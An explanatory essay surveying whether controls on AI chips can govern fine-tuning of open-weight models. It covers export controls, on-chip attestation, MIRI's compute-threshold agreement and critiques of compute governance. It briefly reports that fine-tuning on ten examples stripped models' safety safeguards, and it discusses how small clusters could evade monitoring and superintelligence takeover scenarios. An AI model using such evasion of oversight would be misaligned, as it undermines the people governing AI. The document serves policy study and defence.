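# Can controls on AI chips govern fine-tuning and online learning once model weights are widely copied?

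## Fine-tuning, online learning and the control of AI chips

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model, usually on a relatively small dataset, to fit it to a task or change its behavior. It takes far less computation than training a model from scratch, and anyone with a suitable chip can do it if the model's weights are public. Governments have come to treat advanced chips as one of the few parts of AI they can control. Researchers disagree about how far chip controls can govern fine-tuning, and about how that would change if models learned continuously while people used them.

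### How training changes a model

A modern AI model is a network of simple units joined by connections, and its weights are the numbers that set how strong each connection is. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Anyone who has the file containing the weights can run the model and change it.

Training sets the weights by a step that software repeats an enormous number of times. The model receives an example and produces an output. The software measures how far the output falls from the target and works out, for every weight, which direction of change would shrink the error. Each weight then moves a little that way:

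new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the error with respect to that weight)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number. The formula is the same whether the weights start out random or come from a finished model, so a person who downloads a finished model can continue training it from where its developer stopped.

Developers train AI models in stages. The first and usually the largest is pre-training, in which the model acquires its general abilities by processing billions or trillions of pieces of text, images and other material. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred experts (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

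Post-training covers all training after pre-training, whether by the developer or someone else. Fine-tuning is the common form. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a developer might train a general model further on a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, another form, the model tries things and the software strengthens whatever earned a reward. Some reinforcement learning runs are very large. At the small end, people often leave the original weights unchanged and train only a small add-on called an adapter. The leading method for this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA.

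Inference means running a trained model to get outputs, as when someone asks a chatbot a question. It doesn't change the model's weights. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation of a training run, but models produce a great many answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues judged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that inference already took up most AI computing. A chip in use for AI is therefore more likely to be running inference than training a model.

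Online learning, also known as continual learning, updates a model's weights using data it receives while people are using it, so the chips that answer a question may also adjust the model afterwards. Developers usually collect feedback and then fine-tune the previous version in rounds instead, so they don't have to repeat pre-training whenever the model falls out of date. They also connect models to search engines and databases. Looking up this morning's news or keeping notes on a user's preferences doesn't change a chatbot's weights, so it isn't training, even if the chatbot may seem to have learned something.

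### Files spread and chips do not

To change a model, then, a person needs a copy of its weights and hardware to train on. A company that keeps its weights private controls both. It may sell fine-tuning as a service, but the customer only sends in data; the company's own machines do the training, and the company can turn the job down. With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, the company has no such say. (The developer need not publish the training data or code, which is why an open-weight model is often not open source in the full sense.)

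Open-weight models made up more than half of the commercially available foundation models (general models that others build on) in 2025, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reports that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, with users increasingly posting their own modified versions and adapters. The best open-weight models are not far behind the leading closed models in ability. Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at only several months.

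Once model weights are released, nobody can get them back. Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this hinders many casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone stored or posted elsewhere. A company can fix a flaw in a closed model for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. A closed model would be in the same position if its weights were stolen, though no such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

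Algorithms, data and trained models are information, which can be copied at almost no cost. Chips are much harder to reproduce because making them takes some of the most complicated factories in the world, and while one person is using a chip's full capacity, nobody else can use it. Sastry and colleagues based the general case for regulating AI through computing power, or "compute", on this contrast, and later writers mostly start from their version. To show how hard information is to control, they point out that the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

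They argue that compute matters and that, unlike the other ingredients of AI, it can be governed. Models have improved fairly predictably as developers used more of it, and the amount used for notable systems doubled about every six months, growing some 350 million-fold in thirteen years. Large-scale training is detectable because its power use is hard to hide. An eight-chip server built around the H100, a data-centre chip from the American firm NVIDIA, draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 such chips needs 2,500 servers and more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Chips are excludable, since whoever physically possesses one can stop others from using it. They are also quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and each model of chip has a known speed.

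AI chips are also easier to control because so few firms make them. A government can influence nearly the whole supply through two or three companies. Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced ones, and it depended on machines that only ASML could build.

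The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single sum or multiplication of the kind that training consists of. The total for a training run is roughly:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second on the number formats common in training, and might sustain 40% of that. At this rate the 20,000-chip cluster would need nearly five months to reach 10^26 FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more computation than this to the government. An amount of computation above which a rule applies is called a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10^25 FLOP. Since chips differ in speed, people often state computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s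 that would do the same work.

A single eight-chip server would need about a thousand years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so pre-training at that scale takes far more hardware, which makes it easier to notice and regulate. But a modest fine-tuning job can run on that same server, or on much less. Sastry and colleagues concede in a footnote to their paper that post-training with little compute can change a model's behaviour, including by making it less safe, and that compute governance will be less effective on small users where weights are readily available. They also advise regulators to leave small-scale computing alone, to protect privacy and the many harmless people who use it. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by four of the paper's authors, think the approach fits best where the risk comes from a small number of compute-intensive models.

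The concession has become more important since 2024. According to Bengio and colleagues, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and bigger pre-training runs. Some post-training uses enough computation that a regulator could detect it, so the trend doesn't defeat the argument. But a regulator who watches only pre-training will miss more than before.

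### Three ways to control a chip

Regulators can try to control who gets chips, who may rent them, or what a chip will do.

Export controls are the main example of control over who gets AI chips. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of the chips most relevant to AI, and much of the equipment for making them, to Chinese organisations. It updated the rules a year later. The rules made exceptions for consumer products such as gaming chips, which Sastry and colleagues warned were becoming powerful enough for some of the uses the rules were meant to prevent. Export controls also work only at the point of sale, with no way to check what the buyer, or the next buyer, trains on the chip.

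Most AI developers rent their computing from cloud companies, so regulators can also act through those companies. Under "know your customer" rules, modeled on banks' identity checks, a cloud company must establish who is renting large amounts of compute and for what stated purpose. It already records how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. It does not need to look at the customer's data or code, which protects privacy but leaves the company with little idea of what the customer is making. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers such checks feasible in the near term but notes that a customer refused by one company can split the work among several others or go to another country.

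Control over what a chip will do is the most ambitious of the three, and the only one that could in principle still apply once a chip is in private hands. The basic tool is attestation, a cryptographically signed record that the hardware produces of what it is or what it is running. Some proposals add an operating licence, a time-limited signed permission without which the chip slows down or stops. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, which puts such functions in a separate processor sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. A governed chip is one whose use someone can verify or restrict, through built-in mechanisms like these or through a supervised operator.

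Very little of this exists yet in a form that could withstand a serious adversary. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between eighteen months and four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take four more years for enough of the world's chips to have them. The approach also depends on chipmaking being concentrated, and it may well become less so over the same period. Timing is therefore a problem whether or not the mechanisms can distinguish one kind of computation from another.

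### One operation with different ends

Suppose a company releases a capable open-weight model. A hospital fine-tunes it on its doctors' notes, using a server in the building so that patient records stay on site. A hobbyist fine-tunes it on a minority language that the developer neglected. A hostile group fine-tunes it to help with attacks that the original model refused to help with. All three download the same weights and can use the same public software to apply the same formula to them. They differ in the examples they train on and in what they do with the result.

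It is not obvious which control would stop the hostile group without restricting the others. Export controls don't affect chips that the group already owns. An identity check works only if the group rents chips, rents enough to attract attention, and uses a name that somebody recognises. A forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposes that chips should refuse to load any model without a safety certificate, much as web browsers warn against sites that lack one. The author acknowledges that if only the original, certified versions of models could run, the hospital and the hobbyist would lose their models along with the hostile group. The author would therefore apply the requirement only to dangerously powerful models, and someone would have to decide which models those are.

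There are roughly four views on how much control over chips can do about changes like these once the weights are out. Gomes would let models circulate freely and build the safeguards into the hardware, with chips that attest to the training they carry out and limits on work that lacks this attestation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would confine clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents to monitored facilities and ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, but leave those below 10^22 FLOP unrestricted. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would govern the powerful chips in data centres, probably exempt consumer chips, and accept that small amounts of computing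 will stay outside the system. Others rely mainly on measures other than chip controls. These include filtering training data, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends for making models safer under later modification, and defending against the misuse that still occurs, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

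## The case for controlling model changes through chips

Gomes and Scher and colleagues would both have hardware controls cover work much smaller than the largest training runs, but for nearly opposite reasons. Gomes wants capable models to keep circulating and thinks such controls could make that safer. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI from becoming much more capable. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe.

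### Free models on governed chips

Gomes begins by arguing that people who lose access to open-weight models still want AI, so they use unapproved tools, rent from foreign cloud companies or turn to suppliers outside Western rules. All of this is harder to oversee than what they did before. Poorer countries have the fewest alternatives. Gomes cites a count that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, and GPUs (the usual kind of AI chip) in only 30 of those. A country without such hardware can't train a leading model, but it can download a smaller one and adapt it on the servers it has. Without that option, it depends on a few foreign companies.

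The evidence for this displacement is uneven. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025 despite American export controls on chips, so restrictions by one country don't keep capable models from appearing in another. Gomes also cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. But that survey concerns office workers ignoring company policy, so it provides little evidence about where a hostile group would go if developers stopped publishing weights. Gomes claims only that restrictions can reduce real risks, but that displacement may cancel the gain if nobody offers a supervised alternative.

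Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues weakened the safeguards of both an open model and a closed one by fine-tuning them on as few as ten examples. For the closed model, they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and paid less than $0.20. Gomes infers that keeping weights private does not remove the underlying weakness. This is true, but a company that runs a fine-tuning service can still refuse a job, which the developer of an open model cannot do.

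Gomes concludes that regulators are trying to control the file when they should control the machine that changes it, hence the signed training records and the cap on unrecorded computing. Gomes proposes three rules to start with:

1. Any training run above a set amount of computation, well below the frontier, must leave a signed record of its size and of the chips involved.
2. Models at roughly the scale of today's frontier may run only as registered copies on hardware that can attest to them.
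3. Chips must check in with a licensing authority at intervals, and lose some of their capability if they miss the deadline.

But these rules miss the case that motivated them, fine-tuning on ten examples. That takes so little computation that a logging threshold would have to cover practically all training to catch it. A cap on unrecorded computing low enough to stop it would also stop the chip from doing much ordinary work. Gomes accepts that the starting rules don't restrict what anyone may train. They are meant to make computing visible, and governments could add to them later.

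The second rule is also hard to reconcile with keeping models open. If a powerful model may run only as a registered copy, people who download it don't have the freedom to use it that "open-weight" normally implies.

*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* deals with small changes more directly, because its author would have the chip check a model's safety certificate when somebody tries to run it. Nobody yet knows how to establish that a model is safe, as the author admits, so the certificate might instead confirm that the model is the version its developer published. A model that someone had altered with ten examples would then fail just as surely as one altered with ten million. (An adapter leaves the original weights as they were, so the check would have to cover adapters too.)

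A certificate of originality only preserves whatever safeguards the original model had, so it does little good if that model would already help an attacker. The author assumes that developers generally release models with decent built-in protections, yet the proposal responds to the worry that open-weight models lack the protections of closed ones. The author suggests ASL-3, one of the levels the AI company Anthropic uses to decide how strictly to safeguard its models, as a possible cut-off for models powerful enough to need a certificate.

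The author would put the check in CUDA, the NVIDIA software through which programs use its chips. New chips tend to need recent versions of CUDA, so their owners couldn't easily keep an old version without the check. One commenter thought the check belonged in the chip itself, much as Apple's chips block software that Apple hasn't signed, but warned that NVIDIA's attestation has been tested far less against attack than Apple's protections. The author has built a demonstration using security features of AMD processors and thinks the harder problem is commercial. It isn't clear why NVIDIA would sell a chip that blocks its customers' models. Gomes offers at least a partial answer, that governments could loosen export restrictions for manufacturers that build in certified controls.

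### A halt to more capable AI

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement of November 2025 is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They are less worried about people removing a chatbot's refusals, but the agreement still covers fine-tuning because they count any process that adjusts a model's weights as training. They also count any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, which has its own limit.

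| Amount of computation | Rule above this amount | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Developers must report the run and obtain approval | About 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on post-training | About 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | About 2 years |

The times assume that the chips use a low-precision number format, which doubles their peak speed, and that they sustain half of that doubled peak. Sixteen H100s then perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. Scher and colleagues give the first and last times, and the 73 days come from the same calculation.

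A developer planning a run that needs approval would have to hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the total FLOP. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing, and they would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list.

MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until after training, when it may be too late. It limits computation instead because that can be estimated beforehand. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. MIRI therefore chose a ceiling somewhat below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near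 the state of the art in August 2025. A run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars. The ceiling was also meant to leave a margin for better algorithms, since the computation needed for a given ability has historically fallen about threefold a year and MIRI expected the agreement to take a year or two to come into effect.

The separate limit on post-training is a practical response to models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many had open weights. Scher and colleagues don't think anyone could stop people from using these models, but they think governments could prevent large modifications. Under their proposal, people could keep using existing models and post-train them up to the cap, but would need approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP.

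This is a low limit compared with other proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. The three besides MIRI's would ban training at 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP, and only MIRI's has a fixed ban on post-training. Even MIRI's limits would allow brief fine-tuning. A job with ten examples falls far below 10^22 FLOP, so the hospital, the hobbyist and the hostile group could probably all continue without telling anyone. The cap would apply to large reinforcement learning runs that give an old model new abilities.

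The agreement covers chips so that compliance can be checked. Governments would move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility or monitor it where it stands. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, though MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 notes that a well-funded university lab might. The limit is also meant to slow cheating. Training a forbidden new model on a cluster within the limit would take two years, and MIRI thinks a run that long would be unprecedented and might attract notice.

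For changes to existing models, though, the relevant figure is 73 days. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could break the post-training ban in that time, and 73 days of steady use is much harder to notice than two years.

Larger clusters than this may also go unnoticed. Scher and colleagues expect that governments could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may be quite difficult below 100. In its post on thresholds, MIRI concedes that the 16-chip limit "unfortunately probably isn't reliably monitorable". Tracking chip sales and protecting whistleblowers would help somewhat. MIRI also acknowledges that the limit might have to fall to eight, which would double the time a cheat needs but make the search even harder.

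The main figures haven't changed since. The 2026 conference version by Scher and colleagues has the same training thresholds and cluster limit, and MIRI's summary repeats the post-training cap. The closest thing to a revision is in *The Closing Window*, where Barnett (2026), who co-wrote the agreement, suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, or lowering the size limit, if people learn to train dangerous models across many small clusters at once. Barnett gives no figure for either suggestion.

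Barnett also explains why MIRI focuses much more on controlling training than on controlling models that have already spread. A leading model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run, and the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte. If a catastrophically dangerous model became public, stopping people from using it could be effectively impossible. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if someone could modify it to cause catastrophic harm, even if it is harmless as released. On this view, preventing a catastrophic fine-tune means preventing anyone from training the base model.

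This works only if the open models that exist when the agreement begins are safe enough whatever people do to them. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that the models of the time didn't seem dangerous in the relevant way. That judgment now looks out of date. The 2026 forum post starts from the claim that agents built on leading closed models can already be used for large-scale cyberattacks, and that open-weight models are not far behind. People would be allowed to keep every capable model released before the agreement takes effect and, within the cap, to alter it.

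### What each view has to assume

Both views depend on chip mechanisms, but Ansari finds that none yet meet the standard governance would require. Gomes considers adoption by manufacturers the bigger obstacle, which seems too optimistic if adequate mechanisms still have to be invented.

The scheme from Scher and colleagues at MIRI could start before secure on-chip mechanisms are ready, which they expect to take another two to five years. It would begin with human inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use, and any monitored chips whose use couldn't be verified would be switched off. This would be intrusive and expensive. Gomes's scheme, by contrast, needs new chips from the outset, except where manufacturers can retrofit existing ones.

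The two views also conflict over the chips that escape control. Gomes argues that regulators need only govern new production, since the ungoverned share will shrink as old chips wear out, and notes that governments phased out leaded petrol in the same gradual way. Scher and colleagues reply to this kind of argument that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They are surely right about small changes to a model, because a group that needs only one server can use an unmonitored one even if a million others keep records. But the same objection applies to their own agreement, which exempts every cluster of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer.

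MIRI's remaining assumptions are more demanding. The United States and China would have to agree on the halt and get nearly every other country to join, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. Governments would also have to restrict AI research. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and below two after two years to give the same protection. Barnett cites estimates of yearly improvement ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. The limit would soon cover home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor and don't think anyone should. They worry especially about a discovery that made fine-tuning much more effective, because it could weaken the agreement with little warning.

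### Who controls the controls

A chip that lets a regulator stop a hostile group from training a model might also let a government stop a political opponent from doing so. Gomes takes this objection seriously and cites Vipra (2024), who argues that effective hardware controls would let governments watch and shut down any computing they found inconvenient, and that surveillance tools tend to get used for new purposes. Gomes also cites Heim, who observes that even allied countries may not want chips that another government can switch off remotely.

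The worry is especially awkward for Gomes, who defends open models partly because they free poorer countries from foreign suppliers. A foreign cloud company can cut off a service, but a foreign licensing authority could cripple machines that a poorer country had bought and installed itself.

Gomes's main reply is to divide the power. A chip would slow down or stop only if several parties had signed the command, so that no single government, manufacturer or regulator could act alone. Sastry and colleagues, who proposed the idea, compare it to the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorised person. Independent auditors would have access to a tamper-evident log of every licence and every use of the controls, and civil society groups would have formal seats in the oversight body. The rules would lapse unless the participating governments renewed them. Gomes would give verification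 to regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union or ASEAN, so that rich countries alone would not control it.

Open standards are meant to stop one company or country from controlling the system through its technology. Any manufacturer could build a compatible security processor, although it could still patent its own design. Gomes would also start from the short list of rules above and require multilateral agreement to extend it, which gives chip owners some idea of what they are accepting. The penalties are mild at first, since a missed check-in leads to reduced capability before any shutdown. Owners who work offline could renew their licences periodically.

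These measures would make abuse by a single government harder. They would offer less protection against governments that agree with one another. A small country's safety would depend on whether it held one of the keys, which it might not under MIRI's proposal. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus, and the draft lists remote deactivation of chips among the council's possible powers.

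Requiring two signatures can protect a chip's owner or restrict them, depending on what the signatures authorize. If both powers must agree before anyone shuts down a chip, either can prevent a shutdown. But Scher and colleagues' draft also requires both to approve any training run above 10^22 FLOP, so either can block one. A group of Brazilian hospitals planning a post-training run that large would need permission from Washington and Beijing. The draft provides for exemptions in areas such as medicine, but either power could veto those too.

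The certificate scheme in the forum post raises the same question more starkly, because whoever issues the certificates would decide which powerful models anyone could run. The author asks who that should be but doesn't answer.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse their agreement for authoritarian ends, and they suggest multilateral controls, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. Their main reply is that the present course is worse, because if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, one to ten people might gain unrivalled economic and military power. This is a good reply for readers who expect superintelligence and think the agreement would prevent it. For readers who doubt either, the agreement offers little benefit and requires monitoring that could last for decades.

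The paper also argues that governments already impose similar controls, such as inspecting nuclear facilities and restricting the publication of nuclear research. But few people have any reason to keep a nuclear facility, while good university labs commonly have computing clusters large enough to be monitored.

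## The case for governing large data centres and handling small changes by other means

Gomes and MIRI want hardware controls to reach fairly small training runs. Aarne and Petrie would accept leaving those runs uncontrolled, because they think governed chips can keep the most dangerous models away from anyone who owns only a few ordinary chips. Other writers doubt this because they expect capable models to become small, cheap and public. They would focus more on release decisions, the companies that sell and host AI products, and making attacks harder to carry out.

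### Exempting consumer chips

Aarne and Petrie would fit the flexHEG processor to new data-centre chips, register older chips that lack it, and recall some of those to add it. Gaming chips complicate this plan because the best ones are not dramatically less powerful for AI than the best data-centre chips and are arguably better value. A regulator could ban their sale or make owners register them, but Aarne and Petrie think it could probably just exempt them, provided it took reasonable steps to prevent stockpiling.

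To build a secret cluster out of gaming chips, a government or large company would have to buy a conspicuous share of the supply, and inspectors and intelligence agencies would be looking for such purchases. Distributors might have to show that a random sample of their chips went to ordinary customers. Aarne and Petrie also doubt that anyone will ever be able to train a leading model across many home computers.

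A small malicious group is harder to catch, and Aarne and Petrie accept that it could fine-tune and run models on consumer chips. But they think it would have nothing very dangerous to fine-tune. The processor on a governed chip could encrypt a model's weights before they left the chip, so only other approved chips could decrypt them. A company could then train a model in one governed data centre and run it in another, and a foreign customer could use it privately, but nobody could copy it onto an ordinary machine and alter it. Inspectors would separately check that nobody was training a comparable model elsewhere.

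Aarne and Petrie are less worried about better algorithms, which would force MIRI to keep tightening its limits. They think the same algorithms usually also help the people with the most computing power, so those people stay ahead and can use their better models to build defences. On this view, regulators only need to govern the most capable models of the day, rather than keep any fixed level of ability out of circulation forever.

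Aarne and Petrie also consider the possibility that a handful of consumer chips could turn out to be a serious threat. A government could put controls on new chips, but recalling those that people already own would be impractical. The controls would hardly hinder a malicious group, and they would burden everyone else. In a footnote, they mention a milder option, a small tax on general-purpose ability, which would lead most new consumer chips to resemble games consoles, which make it difficult to run arbitrary software. The world would have to rely on police and intelligence agencies, helped by AI, whatever it did about new chips.

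### If the weights get out

The argument about small groups fails if they can get powerful weights, and Aarne and Petrie's own list of possible attacks shows how easily that could happen. Someone would have to compromise many governed chips to train a forbidden model on them, but might need to compromise only one to extract a finished model. Their scheme therefore protects much better against large training runs than against theft.

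Encryption on governed chips can't control weights that a developer has published, because anyone can download them. A government that wanted to keep a powerful model on governed chips would also have to stop its developer from releasing it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which Aarne and Petrie co-wrote, acknowledges that chips like these could probably govern only the most compute-intensive AI. They could govern the wider use of leading models only if those models never left approved chips.

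For open models, the case depends on the doubtful claim that people with more computing power will stay ahead and protect everyone else. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which each further increase in computing brings a smaller improvement, so the advantage of very large models over "meek" ones shrinks with time. Even a lasting lead would help only if the likely victims benefited from it. AI companies may have the best models, but they don't run the hospitals and power grids that an attacker would target.

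So for models that are already public, Aarne and Petrie's fallback of policing and intelligence work is most of what they have to offer.

### Why a chip can't detect malice

Aarne and Petrie don't think anyone could build a chip that reliably blocks harmful work, because malice "is not an intrinsic property of the computation itself" and usually lies in what somebody does with the result. In their example, the chip performs the same calculation whether an owner is searching a computer system for weak points to repair or a thief is searching for a way to break in. Fine-tuning has the same problem, since a model trained on examples of software flaws could help either of them.

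Some trusted organisation could supply the missing context, but it would then have considerable power over what people may compute. Or the chip could just report what it had done, and governments could handle punishment. But Aarne and Petrie point out that the people most likely to use AI maliciously are also the least likely to care about sanctions.

That leaves cruder rules that don't depend on anyone's intentions. A chip could stop working if it left an approved place or if its licence lapsed. It could run only approved models, or block large unauthorised training runs. Aarne and Petrie think it might also recognise a few especially risky kinds of biological data, and they suggest putting similar processors into DNA synthesis machines to block sequences from known dangerous pathogens. So although they argue that a chip can't detect bad intentions in general, a block may still be worthwhile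 where the data has very few innocent uses.

### From "Big Compute" to proliferation

Many AI rules assume that a dangerous model needs a huge, expensive cluster. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge master's dissertation, calls this the "Big Compute" paradigm. It gives regulators the advantages that Sastry and colleagues describe, but Kembery expected five developments to weaken them:

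- **Small models** come to match the abilities of older, larger ones. Kembery cites an estimate that language-model algorithms double in efficiency about every 8.4 months.
- **Hidden models** escape reporting because they fall below a threshold, because their developers don't report them properly, or because they are in another country.
- **Augmented models** gain abilities after training, through fine-tuning, better prompts or merging with other models.
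- **Decentralised computing** lets people rent chips from many small owners, or train parts of a model in many places.
- **Open-weight models** let people skip most of the work.

These make up what Kembery calls the "Proliferation" paradigm, and each makes the others worse. For instance, progress at the frontier can improve small models directly, because people can fine-tune a small model on a large one's answers. Kembery also thinks "frontier" is a misleading word for the danger and prefers "high water mark", because any older model below the mark is still around and somebody may find a way to improve it.

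Some of this was speculative in 2024. One of the decentralised networks that Kembery describes offered 85 of NVIDIA's A100 chips, when a mid-sized AI company might have had 5,400. Kembery still wanted to keep compute governance, which would remain useful for the largest models and might matter more for small ones. A marketplace for decentralised computing could let anonymous users have a modest amount of computing power, and ask for a name or a purpose from anyone who wanted more. But Kembery concedes that any sort of governance would face a "colossal and impossible task" if a device as powerful as a smartphone were enough to produce dangerous abilities.

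*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) gives later evidence for part of this. Puri, a researcher at RAND, collected test scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach one fairly modest average score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then broke past campaigns of disinformation, email fraud, voice cloning and deepfakes into pieces of text, sound and images, and measured how much computing it would take to generate those pieces with models of under 30 billion parameters (essentially, weights). A single older data-centre chip or a high-end Apple desktop, neither of them under US export controls, could do much of this work. Ten of the older chips would provide more computing power than Puri's upper estimate for every campaign, and would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand.

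Puri also measured ordinary work, such as predicting protein structures and transcribing customers' calls, and found that each job needed more computing than any of the campaigns. A limit on computing low enough to stop the fraudsters would therefore also stop this ordinary work.

There are two reasons not to read too much into these findings. Puri admits that nobody has fully shown that models this small could carry out the campaigns successfully. Aarne and Petrie could also accept all the findings, because they are mainly worried about threats to international security from the most powerful models. They never meant to use controls on chips to prevent voice-cloning fraud, even though it does a lot of damage.

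Researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI have also challenged regulation built around large training runs. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that developers are becoming less able to find out before release what people will eventually do with a model. Users can spend more computing on each answer, connect the model to tools, fine-tune it for a narrow job, or combine it with data that the developer never had. In one example, a new way of spending extra computing on each answer let an open model with four billion parameters match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. They still want developers to test models before release, but they don't think this is enough.

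### Using the time before abilities spread

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* separates two aims that people often treat as one. A government may want to keep track of the most capable current models, or it may want to keep a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from terrorists. Controls on computing suit the first aim, since each new leading model tends to need more computing power than the last. They don't suit the second, because the cost of reproducing an ability falls quickly once somebody has achieved it.

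Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. At first the authorities could watch enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner agrees with Aarne and Petrie that export controls on chips might realistically limit how many groups can build giant clusters, and that mechanisms in the chips might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China. But Toner calls export controls "useless" for stopping someone from stacking eight GPUs in a basement. Toner also doesn't think having better models is enough for defenders, though it may help in some cases. A dangerous ability remains dangerous after a better model appears, unless people have used the time in between to prepare.

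Toner calls that interval an "adaptation buffer" and would use it to strengthen computer systems and public health. Modestly delaying the release of new abilities would lengthen it, as would better forecasts of which abilities are coming. But the interval may be very short. According to Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the best open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. That isn't long enough to retrain the staff of every water company. Under Toner's plan, defenders would therefore have to start preparing when they can foresee an ability, before any model has it.

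Changes to existing models are an even bigger problem for this plan. Toner acknowledges that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. There would then be no buffer, because everyone would already have the weights. Toner doesn't claim that adaptation will definitely work, and is pessimistic about a world where several such threats arrive within a few years.

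Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, are more confident. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they call attempts to stop the spread of AI "brittle" because these depend on a single point of control, and one discovery that made training cheaper could make that control ineffective. They consider chip export controls a modest and often reasonable policy, but think they do little against misuse when public models are at most a few months behind. If controls can delay the spread by only a few months, they think preparing for it should come first.

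Their best evidence comes from computer security. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and defenders have benefited more than attackers, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. This is encouraging, but those programs were narrower than an AI agent that can find a flaw and then exploit it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a rough transition for schools, hospitals and small government agencies, and accept that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run.

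### Decisions before release

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, so its developer's last chance to control it comes before release. OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025, but it could not withdraw its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

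Casper and colleagues want developers to filter harmful material out of the training data and to attack their own models by fine-tuning them before anyone else does. They also suggest releasing a model in stages, starting with limited access, so that developers can see how people use it while they can still change their plans. These measures can't guarantee safety, since enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. Kembery wants developers to compare how much each level of access helps harmless and malicious users. An online fine-tuning service might give researchers most of what they need without releasing the weights to everybody.

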